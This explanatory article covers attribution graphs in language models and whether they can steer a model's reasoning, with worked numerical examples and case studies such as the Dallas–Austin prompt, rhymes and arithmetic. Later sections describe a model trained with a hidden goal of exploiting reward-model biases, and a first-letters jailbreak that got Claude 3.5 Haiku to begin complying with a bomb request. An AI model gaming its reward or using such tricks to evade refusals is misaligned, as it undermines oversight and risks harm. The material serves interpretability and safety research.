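# Can Attribution Graphs Be Used to Steer the Reasoning of Language Models?

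## What is an attribution graph, and what would it mean to steer with one?

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps a language model took to produce one piece of output from a single prompt. The points on the map mostly stand for concepts that were active inside the model as it processed the prompt, and each arrow has a number for how much one point contributed to the next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in their current form in March 2025, and people have used them mainly to describe how a model does something, such as add 36 and 59 or recall which sport Michael Jordan plays. Steering with a graph would mean using it to decide what to change inside the running model in order to move the answer in a direction chosen beforehand. For example, if the graph shows that a model got to "Austin" by way of "Texas", changing "Texas" might change the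 answer as intended. Some technical background is needed to ask precisely whether this works, and whether the graph is the reason when it does.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses a string of tokens to compute a score (a logit) for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. To compute these scores, the model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers (its embedding) and everything earlier layers have added.

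Two kinds of layer write to the stream. Attention layers move information between positions. For example, at the end of a sentence, an attention layer may copy information from the position of "Dallas". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, passing the stream through a set of artificial neurons. Most of these neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

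So interpretability researchers look for other units. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. One way to get features is to train a transcoder, a second network that imitates what one MLP layer does, using features in place of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it in two lines:

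activations = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · activations + b_dec

Here x is what the MLP layer reads from the stream, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it writes when active. Training penalises differences between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, and also penalises total feature activation. The second penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token.

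To test whether people can name the features, Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 at random from a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, a related network that reconstructs a model's activity instead of imitating a layer's computation. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing which network it came from, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. One feature in GPT-2 Small, another small model, responded most to tokens like "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames.

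Current work often uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use it to reduce repetition, since models tend to amplify the same information over many layers and a separate transcoder for each layer then finds the same concept repeatedly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT combined these into features at layer 1. The combined version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that its causal structure differs from the model's.

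### From the model to its stand-in

Put the CLT where the MLP layers were, leave everything else alone, and the result is a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, and checked how often its most likely next token matched the original's. It did so on half the prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to screen out the boring ones.)

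Because the replacement model is wrong half the time, they build a second one, called a local replacement model, for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns (how much each position drew on each other position) and the denominators used to rescale the stream fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every position and layer, it also adds back the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's reconstruction, so its final output matches the original's exactly.

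The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the local replacement model matches the original exactly because error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, and the same correction would produce an exact match even with a bad transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Steering means moving away from that point. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model responds to such a change as the original does, and an exact match on the undisturbed prompt doesn't guarantee any.

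### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model processes its prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the graph's four types of node: token embeddings, active features, output logits, and error nodes. Each error node represents the part of an MLP output that the transcoder could not reconstruct. It has no inputs, and nobody can interpret it. A feature active at two positions in the prompt counts as two nodes.

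The arrow from a source node s to a target node t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the linear weight between the two. In the simplest case, with single-layer transcoders and both features at the same position, the weight is just the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector: how well what s writes lines up with what t looks for. Dunefsky and colleagues made much of this split, because the weight stays the same for every input and only the activation depends on the prompt. For a CLT the weight sums over all the layers that s writes to before t reads, and for features at different positions it also includes whatever the attention layers carry across.

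That last part works only because attention is frozen. An attention layer does two jobs. It decides how much each position should draw on each other position, and it then transports information in those proportions. The deciding is nonlinear, since it multiplies one part of the stream by another and squeezes the results into proportions that sum to one. The transport is linear: multiply the source position's stream by a fixed matrix, scale by the proportion, add. Once the proportions are constants, only the transport is left, and doubling what a feature writes doubles what arrives at the other end. Freezing the denominators turns the rescaling into multiplication by a constant in the same way, and the transcoder has already stepped over the nonlinearity of the MLP. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, reached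 the same strictly linear graph independently. (The cost is that the graph contains no account of why the model attended where it did.)

The arrows into a feature therefore sum to its total input, apart from a constant, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. These thresholds are the only remaining nonlinearity.

### A small invented graph

The standard example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features feed into Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

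The real graph is far too big to calculate by hand. The following one is invented, numbers included, and keeps only the shape.

| Arrow | Strength | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 3 | 0.75 |
| error node → Texas | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 3 | 0.50 |
| capital → "say Austin" | 2 | 0.33 |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | 1 | 0.17 |

Ameisen and colleagues use a quantity they call influence to measure how much one node matters to another, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. They drop the signs of all arrows and divide each arrow by the total arriving at its target, which is 3 + 1 = 4 for Texas and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for "say Austin". This gives the shares in the last column. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them. The influence of Dallas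 on "say Austin" is 0.17 for the direct arrow plus 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 for the route through Texas, or 0.54 in all. Texas has an influence of 0.50, capital 0.33, and the error node 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

For a graph with thousands of nodes nobody traces paths one at a time. Write the shares into a matrix A (a different A from the raw edge strengths above: this one is normalised and unsigned), with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and the influence matrix is

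B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because arrows only run forwards. In the invented graph no path has more than two steps, so A³ is already zero. When several output tokens are in play, Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability; *Circuit-Diff* departs from this and attributes back from one chosen token.

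A node's influence can naturally be read as a prediction of how much "say Austin" would drop if the node were set to zero. If we set Dallas to zero, Texas falls from 4 to 1, since only the error node still feeds it, and its arrow to "say Austin" shrinks in proportion, from 3 to 0.75. The shortcut from Dallas is gone and capital still contributes 2, so "say Austin" drops from 6 to 2.75, a loss of 54%, which equals Dallas's influence. The loss always equals the influence if every arrow is positive and every feature stays above its threshold.

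When some arrows are negative, a node's influence score can be completely different from the effect of removing it. Suppose the shortcut from Dallas in the invented graph inhibits "say Austin" with a strength of −2.25 instead of promoting it with a strength of 1. Dallas then adds 2.25 through Texas and subtracts 2.25 directly, so "say Austin" stays at 2.75 when Dallas is removed. But the influence calculation ignores signs, so it adds the two routes together and gives Dallas a score of 0.62, the highest of any node. Someone who chose the top-ranked feature to change would therefore choose the only one in this graph whose removal has no effect on "say Austin". The raw arrows keep their signs, so a careful reader could catch this from the graph, but not from the ranking alone.

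Some inhibition doesn't show up even in the raw arrows, because the graph includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the suppression succeeds, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so, by default, absent from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

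### Pruning and supernodes

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the graph needs pruning to be readable. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then keeps the arrows that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of ten and the arrows by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary, but they noticeably affect the graph's size. One graph had 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a looser one.

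The remaining features still include many near-duplicates. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, though the acronym depends only on the word starting with a D. Researchers group such features into a supernode and treat it as a single node. "Texas" in the real Dallas graph is one such supernode. The grouping matters for steering because people usually change whole supernodes at once, and researchers must use judgement to choose the groups. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, which at least kept the results from influencing the groups.

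Researchers also used to group the features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the labour, and *ADAG* (2026) forms and describes the groups automatically, in graphs that use raw MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) show descriptions of the features to a language model and ask it to sort them. Their pipeline recovered a supernode for the unspoken middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one.

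### Where the method came from

The core of the calculation dates from mid-2024. Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, used the product of activation and weight to find the earlier features that contributed most to it, did the same for each of those, and joined the resulting paths into a circuit. Their models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Anthropic's two papers of March 2025 added cross-layer features, error nodes and pruning by overall influence. *Circuit Tracing* describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT of 30 million features. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes.

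Open tools followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library and a website, hosted by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph and then change feature values to see how the output changes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and uses it to show that Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B also has a Texas step. By August 2025 users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to a survey by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations.

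Training the transcoders is the most demanding step, but it has become less so. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT for a model with a billion parameters in 17 hours on a single eight-GPU machine. The frozen attention patterns can now be studied too. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that Neuronpedia can draw graphs with interpretable nodes for attention for one model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a technique from the research group OpenMOSS.

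### Three claims about steering

The claim that attribution graphs "work" for steering can mean three things, and evidence for the weakest is often mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

The weakest claim is that interventions can test a graph. A graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. If suppressing Dallas in the original weakens Texas and "say Austin" but leaves "capital" steady, the hypothesis has passed a test. This is the use intended in Anthropic's papers. Steering here is a way to check the graph, and its success doesn't show that the graph was needed to steer, since most people could guess that a model asked about Dallas might represent Texas.

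A stronger claim is that the graph helps to choose what to change. Hundreds or thousands of features are active on a prompt, and the graph narrows them to a shortlist. To support this claim, an experiment has to show that the shortlist works better than simpler ones, such as the features with the highest activation or those whose labels seem relevant. A shortlist from one prompt may also be of little use on another. The joint survey calls attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning that they show how a model computed 57 + 39 but don't directly show how it adds in general.

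The strongest claim is that steering works because of the graph's structure. Someone who only wants a shortlist of features can discard the arrows once the list is complete, but if the structure matters, discarding them should make steering worse. In the invented graph (the original version, with every arrow positive), switching Dallas off closes both of its routes and lowers "say Austin" from 6 to 2.75. Cutting only the arrow from Dallas to Texas leaves the shortcut open and lowers it to 3.75. A list of features can't represent the difference between these two interventions. Evidence for the claim would have to come from experiments in which intervening on the connections does something that turning features up and down does not, or in which steering gets worse when the features stay the same and the experimenter ignores or scrambles the arrows.

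## How is a graph turned into a change inside the model?

A graph describes the local replacement model, but experimenters make their changes in the original model, since that is the one whose answer they want to move. The transcoder supplies the vectors. If a feature has activation 4 and decoder vector d, it accounts for 4d of what an MLP layer wrote to the stream. Subtracting 4d from that layer's real output turns the feature off, and subtracting 8d reverses it. In general the experimenter adds

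(new activation − old activation) × d

and leaves the rest of the layer's output alone, including the part that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

### Choosing what to change

Suppose someone with the invented Dallas graph wants to know whether the model gets to "Austin" by way of "Texas". They first choose a supernode, here Texas. When Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, their Texas supernode had six features, spread from layer 4 to layer 20.

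Experimenters then choose a new value for the feature's activation. The simplest choice is zero, and setting a feature to zero is called ablation. They can also multiply the original activation by some factor, often a negative one. Multiplying does nothing to a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so to insert a new concept, they need a second prompt on which its features are active. Lindsey and colleagues found features for California by graphing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

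The effect of an intervention also depends on the token where it is applied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word at the line break before the second line. They tried the same intervention at different tokens, and it affected the rhyme only when applied at the line break.

After choosing a range of layers, researchers run the model and measure the activations of later features, usually as a percentage of the original, and the probabilities of the next token. With Dallas set to zero, the invented graph predicts 25% for Texas (1 instead of 4), 100% for capital and 46% for "say Austin" (2.75 instead of 6). To match the graph, researchers freeze attention patterns at their values from the original run. The experiment therefore won't show whether the change would have made the model attend somewhere else.

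### Choosing the layers

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. If we steer with it by adding its vector at each of those layers as the model runs, we count the feature's effect more than once.

Suppose a Texas feature stands for one unit of "Texas" written at layer 2 and another at layer 3, and the real MLP at layer 3 writes its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. The residual stream ends up with two units. To remove the feature, we subtract one unit at each layer. But the first subtraction already stops the MLP at layer 3 from writing its unit, so the second leaves the stream at −1 instead of 0. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this excess could become large over many layers.

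They solve this with constrained patching. They record every MLP output from an undisturbed run, then adjust the recorded outputs at each layer in a chosen range to reflect the feature's new value. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the adjusted values and let the model compute the later layers normally. In the example, the outputs at layers 2 and 3 both go from 1 to 0, and the change at layer 2 has no further effect on the MLP output at layer 3. The total is 0, as intended.

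However, knock-on effects can't develop inside the range. If someone changes a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may well respond, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so most or all of that response is lost. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output in the model, so the experiment wouldn't test how the model reacts, but a range that stops earlier leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

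The graph helps to find the layer where the range should end. In the acronym prompt from the previous section, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which sit at layer 13 and above. (The underscores stand for arbitrary letters.) Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that as they extended the range upward, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range would begin to clamp the layers that had to respond.

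For most of the published interventions, the researchers tried a series of end layers and kept the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a supernode can affect the answer, but it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, because the largest effect from a dozen attempts will be larger than a typical one.

Iterative patching avoids the clamping. It recomputes the features layer by layer within the range, so it captures the change's knock-on effects there, but only as the replacement model computes them. At the end of the range, it puts the resulting stream back into the model. It also repeatedly translates the stream into features and back, and the errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph. An iterative patch partly assumes that the original model would have reacted as the replacement does, which is what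 the test is supposed to check.

### Choosing the strength

Here is what the invented graph predicts for different changes, with every feature's threshold at zero.

| Change | Texas | Input to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Texas set to zero | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Texas reversed | −4 | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Dallas set to zero | 1 | 0.75 + 2 + 0 = 2.75 |
| Dallas reversed | 0 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |

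Suppose the runner-up to "Austin" has a support of 2.5 throughout. Setting Texas to zero halves the support for "Austin" to 3, which keeps it in the lead because capital and the shortcut from Dallas still promote it. Removing Dallas also leaves "Austin" in the lead. Multiplying Texas by a factor m gives "Austin" a support of 3 + 3m, so it loses its lead only when m drops below about −0.17. Reversing Texas (m = −1) reduces its support to 0.

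Setting the Texas feature to zero removes its contribution. Setting it to −4 reverses its vector, which then counts against "Austin" and cancels support from routes the experimenter hasn't touched. Reversing a feature therefore makes up for other features that the experimenter couldn't find or didn't include.

In the last row of the table, reversing Dallas changes its activation by twice as much as removing it would. By simple proportion, "say Austin" should fall by 6.5, to −0.5, but it only falls to 1. This is because the input to Texas becomes −2, but a feature's activation can't go below zero unless someone sets it there. Once Texas reaches zero, changing Dallas further can't lower "say Austin" through Texas.

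Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". To change a prediction, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and when they inserted a feature, they often used activations well above its usual ones. They suspect that the features do have the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture those roles incompletely. One difficulty is that constrained patching stops at some layer, so it has trouble capturing a feature's entire effect. Another is that a single feature tends to contribute only part of an effect, with near-duplicates contributing in similar ways.

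The acronym prompt shows how much the right strength can vary between supernodes in one graph. Reversing the "say _A" supernode (a factor of −1) hardly affected the answer, but a factor of −5 did affect it. That supernode has only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it promotes "DAG" only indirectly.

Work outside attribution graphs gives further reasons not to rely on zeroing. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind chatbots' personas, notes that a model may pick up the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so it can recover at one token what the experimenter removed at another. Later parts of a model can also adjust when an earlier part is removed, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair makes ablation understate a component's importance. It proposes treating any intervention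 as a dose on a continuous scale, where +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. On this view, a single ablation tests only one dose, and the effects of other doses are worth measuring too.

Stronger interventions are more likely to change which features are active, and the graph lists only those that were active beforehand. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in small models, using sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of top-scoring features at each position. Weakening one feature by a tenth changed which features were active at the next layer in 19–25% of cases. Setting it to zero did so in 74–89%, and multiplying it by four in 95–99%. The features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change at the next layer. But in a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature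 with a positive score, such features accounted for only 5% of it, so it's hard to say how serious the problem is for cross-layer transcoders. Still, a factor of −5 takes the model far from the run that the graph describes.

One response is to include the steering strength in the attribution calculation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the effect of steering spreads from layer to layer. It criticizes calculating this at a single strength, since one feature's effect on another can change as the steering gets stronger. Its method adds up the contributions over the whole path from no steering to the chosen strength. The resulting graph describes what the steering did, whereas an ordinary attribution graph describes a run without steering.

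### What the software lets people do

In circuit-tracer, the open library from Hanna and colleagues, a user specifies an intervention by giving a layer, a token position, a feature number, and the value the feature should take. Their example sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0. The library returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations. It uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a version limited to direct effects. Users can change any feature on any text without a graph.

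To swap Texas for California in Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the features they were changing to take effect. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. That is presumably their value on the Oakland prompt, since multiplying an inactive feature by ten would leave it at zero. There is no standard setting, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses defaults of −2 for the features it suppresses and 20 for those it promotes.

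The library can also keep an intervention going while the model writes. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position after the start-of-text marker. Gemma continued in English. This matters more for steering reasoning than changing a single token does, because a model that reasons in writing produces many tokens before its answer.

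People can steer a model on Neuronpedia without writing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced this option in August 2025. A user selects nodes from a graph, which they can group into supernodes, then clicks "Steer" and sets a strength. They can also search for a feature that isn't in the graph, such as one for California, and add it at a position they choose. At launch, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens, which is far too short for most written reasoning, and steering didn't yet work for Qwen3-4B, the only available model that writes out its reasoning.

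As of version 0.5.0, the library covers larger models. In its documentation, Hanna and colleagues list transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, but they mention steering on Neuronpedia only for Gemma-2-2B.

### What a successful test is evidence of

Suppose someone sets Dallas to zero in the original model, all the readings match the invented graph's predictions, and the model no longer answers "Austin". How much of this could have turned out differently?

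The experiment was almost certain to show a fall in Texas, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the graph's arrow from Dallas to Texas. It does this inside the original model, with attention frozen and the MLP outputs clamped. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that agreement is guaranteed if the range of layers ends where the target feature reads. The lack of change in capital is weak evidence for the same reason, since the calculation gives no effect within the range if the graph has no arrow from Dallas to capital.

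The real evidence comes from indirect effects. Of the 3.25 that "say Austin" loses in the invented graph, 1 comes directly from Dallas and 2.25 comes through Texas. If the clamped range extends to the layer where "say Austin" reads its input, the clamping blocks the route through Texas, and "say Austin" falls only from 6 to 5. The experimenter would see the predicted feature fall but learn nothing about whether the model reasons through Texas. With a shorter range, the original model's own MLP layers have to respond to the loss of Texas, and they may not respond as the transcoder would.

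Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a prediction can fail beyond the clamped range. A direct effect may be real but too small to matter next to mechanisms that the graph missed, or a chain of steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because clamping guarantees the direct effects but not those changes.

A change in output can be weak evidence, because a strong enough disturbance of almost any kind might stop a model from answering "Austin", especially if the experimenter has tried several layers and strengths. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* controls for this by repeating the intervention on the same number of features at each layer, chosen at random from outside all the labelled supernodes. If that also stops the model from answering "Austin", the original result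 is little evidence about the role of the Texas features.

When Lin suppressed the Texas step on Neuronpedia, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls results like this "pretty strong evidence" for the Dallas graph, though not proof. The graph gives a reason to expect a different capital, but not Albany in particular. Replacing Texas with California is a more demanding test because the experimenter can predict the exact answer, "Sacramento", before running the model.

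## Can a step of unspoken reasoning be rewritten?

In at least one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing Texas with California produces "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the Dallas prompt, using the California features they had found with "Oakland". The model answers in one forward pass, a single run through the layers that ends in one token, so it cannot write down the name of a state first.

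They also suppressed supernodes one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other states' capitals, while suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. So the model does seem to combine a place with a kind of answer, as the graph shows, and the California swap changed only the place. If the injected features had merely made the model talk about California, it might have answered "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco".

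The Texas features alone don't account for the answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "capital" features, "say Austin" weakened while the Texas features stayed largely unchanged. The Texas features may still favour the capital to some extent whatever the question is. They have direct arrows to "Austin", and one of them responds to text about law and government in Texas, which might well point to the capital.

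The swap also worked for other places, but the ones that aren't US states needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism already running on the prompt. It's also possible that a large enough injection for almost any country or region makes the model name its capital, so the swaps between states are better evidence. The large-scale experiments on state capitals, described later, test how often those swaps succeed.

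### Changing the operation

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed whether the model gave a word's opposite or its synonym. They first asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have much the same shape. Features for "antonym" and features for "small" together lead to features for saying "large", and a separate group tracks the language. The researchers then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The English answer became "little", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In French and Chinese, the model also gave a synonym in the right language, so the intervention is unlikely to have just promoted the word "little".

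Lindsey and colleagues could also change the other two ingredients. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Many features responded to the words "small" and "hot", so they picked the ones with the most influence in the graph. Here the graph helped them choose what to change, but they don't report whether a different selection of features would have worked as well.

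This result calls for caution for two reasons. The synonym features had to be made six times as active as they were on their own prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues call unnatural, although the switch began to take effect at about four times that activity in all three languages. The graph also misses a step, because the antonym features seem to promote "large" partly by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. The swap is therefore better evidence for the features' labels than for the arrows between them.

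### A sum that almost works out

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main routes. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. In the other, features for the last digits, "_6" and "_9" (the underscore stands for any digit), feed a feature for "_6 + _9", which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the routes give 95. The explanation the model generates when asked how it got the answer is that it added the ones and carried the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

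Anthropic's researchers reversed the "_6" features. This weakened the last-digit route but hardly changed the estimate, and the model confidently answered 98. When they reversed the "_9" features instead, it answered 91. If the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, 9 + 9 = 18 would explain the 8 in 98, but 6 + 6 = 12 would have made the second answer 92.

The researchers published both results and advised readers to take such "numerology" with a grain of salt. The first result alone would have looked like a precise prediction. Together, the results support the separation of the routes, since both wrong answers stay in the nineties, but they don't support the explanation of where the new last digit comes from. Similarly, reversing the "_6 + _9" feature further along the route spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers instead of moving them to a particular one.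 Suppressing a step can therefore show that it matters without letting researchers predict what the model will do instead.

Inserting a step does better here too. The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of its effect went through later features for the sum, so this result confirms more than the graph's direct arrows.

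### When the researchers remove a step

Some of the case studies remove a step without putting a chosen one in its place. In one, Lindsey and colleagues described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. In the graph, preeclampsia features get most of their input from the pregnancy and blood pressure features, and they promote features for both symptoms. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active.

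When the researchers suppressed preeclampsia, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. The model plausibly fell back on its second choice, but many illnesses cause loss of appetite, and the graph gave no reason to expect that symptom in particular. Injecting features for some other disease and predicting the symptom would have been a harder test, closer to the California swap. The preeclampsia case was also a textbook one. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing diagnoses at all.

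Familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer, and attempts to steer this mechanism gave mixed results. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features on the Michael Batkin prompt, the model stopped declining and named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the same features on the Michael Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". But turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, and the interventions that did work needed activations far above those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

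The researchers then used the mechanism on a real mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. This is a useful correction, but the researchers already knew that the original answer was false.

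Lindsey and colleagues also experimented on a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting its known biases. For example, the trained model would follow a list of law schools with advice to call 9-1-1 or to vote. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases that were active in nearly every conversation, and the graph linked them to the added advice. Of 50 sampled answers, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

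On another prompt, the same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph showed only a weak route from the bias features to "chocolate", and stronger routes from features for recipes in general. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak route can decide the answer when another answer is almost as likely, or when the intervention is strong, so changing a feature can change the answer even if the number on its arrow is small.

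### Adding a step that the model left out

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a trick for getting around Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals. The user asked the model to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and to say how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply, refusing only at the start of its next sentence. According to the graphs, it had assembled the word letter by letter without forming the idea of a bomb, and even after writing the word, it didn't connect the word with the request for instructions.

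This suggests a missing step, which the researchers tried to supply. A feature for "making a bomb" became active later in the model's answer, but it wasn't active on the word itself. When they activated it there, at ten times its later value, the model could refuse immediately. Features that respond to the word "bomb" in general had much less effect, and never raised the probability of refusal above 6% at any strength they tried. This small comparison used a single prompt, but it suggests that the choice of feature matters and that an obvious label isn't always a good guide. As with the "can't answer" features, the researchers had to compare several graphs to find the "making a bomb" feature, because it was inactive at the point where they needed to intervene.

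The refusal appeared only when the model's attention was free to respond to the change. In a related experiment, the graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped the model change course with the word "However". Setting these features to zero made the model refuse more directly, without the "However", when attention was frozen, but made it keep complying when attention was free. Someone who ran only the frozen version would expect the intervention to make the model safer, when in normal use it does the opposite.

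### Planned rhymes

The longest-range case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, with input from features for the sound of "it". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, where they had helped produce the word "like".

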